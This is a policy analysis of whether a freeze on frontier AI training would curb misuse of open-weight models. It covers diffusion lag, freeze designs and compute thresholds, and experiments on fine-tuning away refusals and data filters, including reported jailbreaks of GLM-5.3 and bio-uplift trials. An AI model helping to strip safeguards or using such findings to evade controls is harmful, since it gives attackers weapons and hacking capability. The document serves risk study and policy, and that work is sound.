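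The lag also depends on when it is measured. On the day Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, presumably because newer ones had come out. On this measure, open-weight developers would have been almost level at the start of a freeze in late October but clearly behind at the start of one in December.

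### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its figures are too low. One is that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or competitive reasons, so outsiders compare open-weight models with a frontier that is already out of date. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so the choice of date alone can change the measured lag by four months. The release date is more relevant to misuse by ordinary criminals, who could not have used o3 before then. The announcement date matters more for judging what a company already has on its servers and could publish.

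Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tasks differ, so some of the extra gap may reflect a real weakness at that kind of work. On an unusual Epoch AI test that has models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models lagged the frontier by about seven months.

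Incomplete elicitation could make the measured lag too long. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best through better instructions, tools or further training. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. CAISI also left the model's trained refusals in place. A determined attacker would remove those refusals and have months to improve the instructions, tools and training.

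### Biology

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the lag in biology, where the potential harm is greatest, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did, and in more detail. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test measured the model's willingness to help, not its skill.

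Ordinary science benchmarks don't settle the matter either. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. The test can hardly separate models that are all so close to the maximum score, and it covers knowledge available in any good university library.

Practical laboratory skill would be a better comparison. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing experimental protocols and troubleshooting failed experiments. The same report, using outside data, put open-weight models four to eight months behind in general. If that lag also held for laboratory skills, open-weight models would acquire them within a year of closed models. Open-weight developers who leave dangerous biology out of their training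 data might lengthen the lag.

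## How misuse risk would develop under a freeze: theoretical arguments

Benchmark comparisons cover a period in which closed developers kept advancing and open-weight developers kept following them. There are no measurements of what open-weight developers would do if a freeze stopped the closed ones, but a simple calculation can at least show which assumptions matter most.

If F(t) is the level of the best closed model at time t and L is the diffusion lag, the best open-weight model is at F(t − L), the level closed models reached L months earlier. Epoch AI's average for the lag is six months under its stricter rule, and the frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index. With these figures, and the frontier's level set to 100 on the day the freeze begins, open-weight models start at 93, half a year's progress (7 points) behind. These figures and the projections based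 on them are illustrative. A general index is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone grow a virus, and nobody knows which score would be dangerous.

The outcome depends on what the freeze forbids. Consider three designs:

- A, a record ban: nobody may train a model more capable than the best existing one, but developers below that level may go on training and publishing.
- B, a size cap: nobody may start a large training run, however weak the resulting model, but people may keep, run and publish existing weights. The 2025 draft treaty is roughly of this kind.
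- C, a size cap with a publication ban: the same cap applies, and nobody may publish any more weights.

The table gives the level of the best open-weight model, with the best closed model in brackets.

| | At the start | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 93 (100) | 100 (107) | 121 (128) |
| A: record ban | 93 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| B: size cap | 93 (100) | 93 to 100 (100) | 93 to 100 (100) |
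| C: size cap and publication ban | 93 (100) | 93 (100) | 93 (100) |

The record ban makes no difference to open-weight models for the first six months. They reach a score of 100 with or without it, because they are catching up with work that closed developers finished before the ban began. After two years, they score 21 points lower than they would have without the ban, but 7 points higher than on the day it started.

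Whether this matters for a particular crime depends on how capable a model must be to enable it. Suppose a model must reach 90 to help an amateur past the step that now defeats them. Open-weight models have already reached that level, so all three designs come too late. If the level is 97, only closed models have reached it. The record ban would allow open-weight models to reach it in less than four months, while the publication ban would prevent this. If the level is 110, all three designs prevent the crime for as long as the assumptions hold.

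The size cap alone gives a range because, as under the draft treaty, companies could still publish the closed models they already had. Most would have good reason not to, since the best model that anyone may legally own would be worth a lot of money. But if even one company published a closed model better than the existing open-weight ones, everybody would have access to it. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 3.5 points more than Kimi K2.6, then the leading open-weight model. Meta had published the weights of its earlier Llama models. If it had also published Muse Spark's, open-weight models would have gained three months of progress in a day.

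The size of the cap also matters. If it were as high as the example in the Pause Button proposal, open-weight developers might go past 100, because the rule would limit how much computation they used rather than how good their models were.

### Better methods

The same money buys a better model every year, but the calculation so far assumes that only larger training runs produce better models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this improvement as p = f_a(f_h(i)). An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations on current chips, and current algorithms, f_a, turn those operations into performance, p. Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

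Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. The biggest spenders normally stay ahead because they benefit from the performance effect too, but performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, after which the leaders had almost nothing left to gain while everyone else caught up.

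A record ban would create such a ceiling by law. The access effect would continue below the ceiling, so more and more people would be able to train a model at level 100. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, a $100 million training run would cost about $8 million after two years and $600,000 after four. At that price, developers would include people with no reputation to protect and no interest in safeguards.

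Better methods also weaken a size cap. Suppose governments had capped training in March 2023 at the level of GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The cap would have permitted Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 that used just over a quarter as much computation as GPT-4 and scored 22 points higher. This example overstates how much progress the cap would have allowed, because researchers were free to look for better methods in the meantime and could learn from closed models that the cap would have ruled out. Still, a size cap without limits on research would probably have done little to hold back open-weight models.

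Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The time until a small run can match an earlier large one is log(ratio of the two runs' computation) ÷ log(yearly factor). Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 66 times the draft treaty's ceiling. A developer who stayed at the ceiling could match GPT-5 after 3.8 years if the yearly factor is 3, or after one year if it is 60. A run of 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored, could match DeepSeek-R1 after 18 months to five and a half years.

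Barnett concludes that a freeze lasting more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict research. They could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government that recruited them for a secret programme might have trouble hiding it. Inspectors would have much less evidence if AI systems could do the research themselves. The sponsors of the US bill think today's models already can, and the draft treaty would let people keep running them.

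Specialised biology models are a separate problem because some need very little computation. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but accept that some may do so in small specialised ones. They put AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under two hours, and no plausible cap on training would prohibit a run of that size.

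People can also get more out of a model whose weights never change. They can write better agent software, which lets the model use tools, keep notes and check its own work, and they can pay for more attempts as chips get cheaper. Barnett points out that if a dangerous task needed a great deal of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and a treaty would already have inspectors there. However, the 2025 draft treaty would have them look only for illegal training.

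Even slow progress of this kind would matter over a couple of years. Open-weight models start 7 points behind, so gaining 3.5 points a year, a quarter of the frontier's recent pace, would bring them to 100 in two years even under design C. Moonshot's three months of post-training on Kimi K3 make that seem plausible, though a treaty might forbid an effort on that scale.

### Distillation and chips

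Open-weight developers might fall short of the frozen frontier if they make progress mainly by copying the leading developers or by renting chips that a government can take away.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe progress since 2022 as a cycle in which a closed developer makes a breakthrough, and other developers then work out what it did and catch up. Open-weight developers needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model to reason at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier et al. treat as the start of the age of AI agents. By their count, the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each new cycle. Yet they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

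If that account is right, a record ban would suit open-weight developers fairly well. They would have no new breakthrough to work out, and the closed models they learn from would presumably still be on sale. But distillation would help them less as they neared 100. If the freeze began just after a breakthrough, they would have more to learn, so the six months in the calculation could be too short.

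A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly tests what happens when followers lose chips. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries instead of importing them, and the US export-control agency, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop this way around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips meant for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s.

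That is much looser than the draft treaty. At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, 750 H100s could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. Even so, the companies expect the rule to hurt. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all access to computing power abroad could stretch the usual six months between its major releases to 12 or more (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That would push its next flagship, Kimi K4, to about the middle of 2027. A 12-month interval would by itself add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its newest model would on average be six months old instead of three. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, which is about what Moonshot's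 average lag would then be.

Distillation has become harder too. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had got better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. Both companies had workarounds, though. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and looked for chips in Europe and from Chinese manufacturers. Z.ai has started using its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, and has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese documents, also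 describes distillation as a way to offset the shortage of chips.

All this is weak evidence about a freeze. The forecasts come from unnamed insiders, who made them when the rule was a week old, and the worst forecast assumes a complete loss of access that hasn't happened. The rule also leaves Chinese companies free to train on whatever chips they have at home, whereas a treaty that China had signed would not.

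Under a record ban, slower progress by open-weight developers would only delay their catching up with the frontier, unless governments also stopped them from training. At half their old speed, they would be at 96.5 after six months instead of 100, and would reach 100 after a year. The figure for two years stays the same. Slowing them helps much more when the frontier is still moving, because then they never catch up.

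### Time for defenders

A delay can still be useful if people use the time, and Helen Toner bases a strategy on this in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI may soon make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release new bioweapons, and that a single attack could kill millions. But she thinks trying to keep such AI out of criminals' hands forever would be "both ineffective and freedom-damaging".

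Toner's main reason is that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. The frontier needs more chips and money every year, so it remains easy to find. Preventing misuse requires controlling a fixed capability, and once someone has built a model with that capability, the cost of building another falls quickly. Toner asks readers to imagine nuclear technology improving until a bomb needed only the traces of uranium found in ordinary soil, so that inspectors would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Controls on real nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Large training runs have a comparable bottleneck in chips, but already published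 weights do not.

On Toner's argument, a freeze would be a clumsy way to prevent misuse because it is a rule about the frontier. But the cost of a capability starts falling rapidly after someone has achieved it, and a freeze might stop anyone from achieving the worst capabilities. Toner's argument doesn't address this advantage, though it doesn't extend to capabilities that closed models already have.

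Toner recommends using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its arrival in models anyone can get. During that time, governments could help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop medicines that work against many viruses at once and stockpile protective equipment. They could lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue similarly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that as more developers build advanced AI, it gets harder to control what they build and how it spreads, so governments should also try to reduce the harm from a given amount of spread.

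The calculation gives a rough idea of how a freeze would change the buffer. If closed models reached a capability on the day the freeze began, open-weight models would normally have it six months later, and a record ban wouldn't change that. Under a size cap with a publication ban, defenders would have two years instead, assuming gains of 3.5 points a year from better software and fine-tuning. Two years is enough to change some laws and replace some equipment, but not to rebuild a country's water systems.

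Capabilities beyond the frozen frontier are harder to prepare for. At present the largest companies usually discover a new danger first, which gives everyone else some warning. If small developers gradually passed the frontier during a freeze by using better methods, no large company would have got there before them, and others might learn of a new capability only when somebody used it.

A freeze might also hurt defenders. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading developers could use their stronger models to protect people from weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do. A freeze would deprive defenders of future, stronger models, but how much this matters depends on its design. Without a freeze, defenders with the best closed models stay 7 points ahead of attackers with open-weight ones as both improve. Design C would preserve that lead and give defenders longer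 to use it. The record ban would remove it within six months, and defenders would then have to rely on large companies' ability to run many more copies of a model than a criminal could.

The loss would be greatest in computer security, where a better model can find a flaw and often help to fix it. It would be smaller in biology. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. Many of the defences Toner lists, such as masks and checks on DNA orders, need no advanced AI. Toner thinks that stronger models can help defenders "to some extent in some cases" but treats them as one part of defence.

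She also acknowledges that the strategy could fail. The buffer might be too short, infrastructure operators might be too slow, or someone might find a technique that suddenly made published models much better at hacking. Such a technique could be found as easily during a freeze as at any other time. Her argument doesn't rule out a freeze. It excludes the danger of losing control of AI, and she thinks that controls on chips could help to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Someone could consistently want a freeze to prevent loss of control and rely on adaptation to deal with misuse.

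### The cost of starting late

Every figure in the table rises if governments wait. At 14 points a year, each month of delay adds about 1.2 points to what open-weight models can do on the first day of a freeze. If governments took a year to agree on design C, those models would start at 107, higher than the 100 they would end up at under a record ban that began today. A delay of more than six months adds more points than the difference between the strictest design and the loosest.

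A supporter of delaying the freeze could reply that defenders would also have better models by then, and could use them to repair a lot of software before the freeze began. But defenders would have to do this within the lag, before attackers had equally good models.

Barnett argues that delay would also make the freeze harder to enforce. Over time, more chips end up in more countries. Companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to spread one training run over many separate sites, which would let people use clusters too small for inspectors to notice. A method can't be unpublished, so Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can say in advance at what point these changes would make a freeze unenforceable, and governments might only find out afterwards that they had waited too long.

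Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before they decide on a freeze. They could find out where the chips are, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. These measures would make it easier to stop large training runs later, but they would have no effect on the weights that developers publish in the meantime.

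## What fine-tuning adds to a released model: experiments

Fine-tuning can stop a downloaded model from refusing harmful requests, and it can make the model better at harmful tasks. If it only removes the refusals, the danger is still limited by the skills the model already had. Added skill is the bigger problem for a freeze, because a model that was harmless when governments agreed to leave it alone might become dangerous.

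### Refusals

Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals with little loss of ability. After OpenAI did this to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, the model refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on general tests held up. Outsiders have done the same to many other open models and posted the results online. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but in *TamperBench* (2026), a stress test of 21 open-weight models, defences added late in training largely failed.

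O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that one of the stronger defences quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to work on safety. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. The safety work seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits the other results. Anyone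 judging a freeze should assume that published models will help with anything they are capable of doing.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computation, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

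For biology, they trained the 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss to search the web as it worked, and gave it questions about laboratory practice and hazardous biology. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which players break into a program to find hidden text. They blocked websites that published the solutions.

The experiments tested whether the model would reach "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's risk framework. In biology, a High model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 was the main point of comparison.

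The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the team had built a dataset to fix that weakness.

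The hacking training improved the model very little. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model in the comparison, including o3, failed completely unless the testers gave hints. Most of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

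According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues also thought that publishing it would add little risk, because on most biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well. They had not given those rivals the same hostile training, so they underestimated them. This strengthens OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss, since the rivals would have scored higher with that training. But misuse under a freeze would depend on the most that anyone could get out of any published model, which the experiments did not measure for the rivals.

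The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerned one model from August 2025, measured against a closed model that open-weight models have since far surpassed. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. Thirteen months later, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own.

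### How Z.ai made GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. It had released the previous version, GLM-5.2, in June. Both use the same base model, and Z.ai attributes "every gain" to post-training in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai measured a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome, and a smaller rise from 77.2% to 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws.

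According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai applied the reinforcement learning it had used for GLM-5.2 to many more simulated workplaces. In one, the model had to work out why an engineer's training pipeline had slowed down, fix it and prove that the fix had not made the results worse. Z.ai's staff could not build enough simulated workplaces themselves, so they had AI agents build some. Another agent graded the attempts, and its grades counted only if it had accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

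Z.ai deliberately included tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, but it did not intend the model to become so much better at exploiting them.

This casts doubt on part of OpenAI's reasoning a year earlier. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that hacking practice had improved gpt-oss so little, because the model had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, such as using tools. But those were the skills it lacked when it failed, and long software tasks like Z.ai's exercise them. The comparison is imperfect because GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, six times as many as gpt-oss. Still, OpenAI's test showed only how dangerous one team could make one model, and more post-training on a larger model improved hacking ability much more.

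### Would a limit on post-training have caught it?

The 2025 draft treaty would ban post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Z.ai has not published how much computation it used, so we have to estimate it.

Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its weights at a time, and *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on this line of models, says the base model was trained on 27 trillion tokens. If the base model of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 was trained on the same number of tokens, its training took about 6 × 40 billion × 27 trillion, or 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft's ban on post-training would start at about 1.5% of that.

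In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate its attempts before learning from them, which adds about two operations per weight for each token. Each token then takes around 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 310 billion tokens. GLM-5.3 generates about 75,000 tokens per task on Z.ai's own coding benchmark. At that length, Z.ai would have reached the ban threshold after about four million attempts and the approval threshold after 400,000.

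Z.ai probably also had enough chips to put 10²³ FLOP into this training. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, relays a statement by Z.ai that it had expanded the training "over the past month". At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, 39 H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. Reinforcement learning usually keeps chips much less busy, but even at a tenth of that speed, 390 would be enough. Z.ai serves a popular model to customers around the world, so it probably had more than that to spare for its flagship.

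So the run almost certainly passed 10²² FLOP and probably passed 10²³. Under the draft, it would have needed approval from inspectors, who would probably have had to forbid it. This favours a freeze that covers post-training, because a rule that limited only new base models would have allowed GLM-5.3.

An outsider would find it hard to repeat what Z.ai did. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that training on a stronger model's answers can't reproduce the simulated workplaces or the systems that run them at scale. But it also reports a growing market of companies selling ready-made simulated workplaces to Chinese developers, and others could presumably buy them too.

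Chips are also an obstacle. The attacker OpenAI imagines has a million dollars, enough for 250,000 hours on an H100 at $4 an hour. Someone limited to the 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would need 21 months to use those hours.

Memory limits make fine-tuning even harder. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which three H100s can provide. Training all its weights would typically take more than ten bytes per weight, or over 7,500 gigabytes, but 16 H100s have only 1,280. Lighter methods that train only a small set of added weights would fit, but it is unclear whether they could produce gains as large as Z.ai's.

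### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of language models

Fine-tuning a model for misuse might be harder if the model never learned the dangerous information than if it only learned not to discuss it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some, they first filtered out text on biology that might help with weapons. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the collection by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a long list.

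The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on questions about the missing biology. The researchers then fine-tuned them on that material. Fine-tuning usually removes safeguards added after the main training within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The team also trained models on false biology, but this often raised their scores on questions about real biology.

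Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find documents containing it don't need the model to find them. But a beginner might still need help understanding them. No defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents.

Later work has made these results look less impressive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who had suitable text and knew how to train a model. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo et al., 2026) shows that the measured resistance can largely disappear, so removing data does not guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn what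 was removed.

Mild filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the reduction.

A stronger version of the idea is to make a model worse at a subject while it learns everything else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a merely filtered one before it could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The advantage grew with size, from only threefold in a model a ninth as large. But the largest model still needed only 2.1 million tokens, up from 100,000, which is roughly the length of 16 novels.

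### Biology models

Some AI models work with genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers usually publish the weights, and several developers have relied mainly on excluding data on dangerous viruses from training as a safeguard. Evo 2, which models DNA, was trained without data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well that exclusion survives fine-tuning. Their framework, BioRiskEval, measures how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus is. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one H100, Evo 2 could predict the sequences of a viral species it had not been trained on about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. This worked only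 when the new species was closely related to those in the fine-tuning data. In two tests with more distant relatives, a much longer run improved predictions modestly in one and hardly at all in the other.

Fine-tuning also improved predictions of how mutations affect a virus. After 29 hours on an H100, their correlation with laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16, close to that of a protein model whose makers had not filtered out viruses. The team could get similar predictions from Evo 2's internal activity before any fine-tuning, so excluding viral data had not removed all of this ability. But a correlation of 0.16 is weak, and Wei and colleagues write that the model's abilities are "still limited and not readily exploitable". They tested only one model, and no unfiltered Evo 2 existed for comparison.

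Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, solved that last problem by training their own protein models with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. Larger models lost more performance, although most of the largest model's loss was on a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. This cost between $47 and $79 for the largest model, which has three billion weights, and less for smaller ones. Filtering may therefore protect larger models better, but undoing it cost very little at every size tested.

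### Models already published and models still to come

Nearly all of these experiments needed far less computation than any proposed limit. The table compares them with the draft treaty's thresholds. Where a study gives no total for computation, the estimate uses either six operations per weight per token or Maiwald and colleagues' assumption of about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour.

| Fine-tuning | Computation (FLOP) | Under the 2025 draft |
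|---|---|---|
| Undoing suppression in a one-billion-weight model (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | Unrestricted |
| Undoing the filter in a language model (O'Brien and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | Unrestricted |
| Undoing the filter in the largest protein model (Maiwald and colleagues) | 1.4 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Unrestricted |
| The 29-hour run on Evo 2 (Wei and colleagues) | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | Unrestricted |
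| An attacker who spends $1 million (Wallace and colleagues) | 3 × 10²³ | Banned |
| GLM-5.3 | Unpublished, probably over 10²³ | Approval needed, probably banned |

A freeze like the draft could therefore stop a company from openly repeating what Z.ai did, but it could not stop people from undoing a filter in a model they have already downloaded. Undoing the largest of these filters would take less than 1% of the computation that triggers the draft's approval requirement. The real obstacles are finding suitable data and knowing how to use it. However, the tested models were small, and restoring one to its unfiltered level does not make it dangerous. Nobody has published a comparable test on an open-weight model near the frontier.

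We also don't know how much further training could improve the best released models. A determined effort to improve gpt-oss added little, while Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months. Further training helps most when the developer stopped training early, and outsiders can't tell from the weights how much a model could still improve.

Developers could make later models safer by filtering the training data from the start. A freeze could make this harder, because filtering means training a new base model, and the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a sixth of what GLM-5.3's base seems to have needed. Developers could publish smaller filtered models, but these would probably be weaker than the unfiltered ones already in circulation, and someone planning an attack would use an old one instead. A record ban, which forbids only models better than the current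 best, would allow filtered models up to that level, but it would also let careless developers publish unfiltered ones.

Filtering is also much better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can drop papers on dangerous viruses from the training data and still have a good programming assistant. Hacking skill is harder to remove because an assistant that can find bugs in its user's code can also find them in other people's. Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed good at hacking even though Moonshot had reportedly removed hacking data.

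## Biological weapons: controlled trials and laboratory tests

The models left over after a freeze could do the most harm in biology. How much depends on whether AI as capable as today's downloadable models gives people real help. Besides knowing about viruses, someone trying to make one has to get the materials, keep cells alive and repeat delicate procedures until they work. The best evidence comes from uplift trials, which measure how much existing models help people and therefore how much help would remain available after a freeze.

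### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place between June and August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked without instruction in a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests, so they resembled open-weight models more closely than public chatbots do.

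The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The team chose a virus that cannot copy itself and that, according to Active Site, scientists generally consider simpler to build than influenza. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
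|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI helped most with growing cells, which people with AI managed about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet-only group succeeded at this task.

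The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. They therefore did a post hoc analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

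For the three core tasks together, AI multiplied the success rate by an estimated 1.32, which would raise it from 6.6% to 8.7%. The top of the interval, 2.35, would raise it to about 16%. The AI group also got further before failing, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. So the AI of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little, but less than most of the people surveyed in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) had expected.

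A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of taking one virus through the whole process. But an attacker could spend years on the project and recruit helpers, while participants could not ask anyone for advice or study between sessions.

### Larger gains on paper

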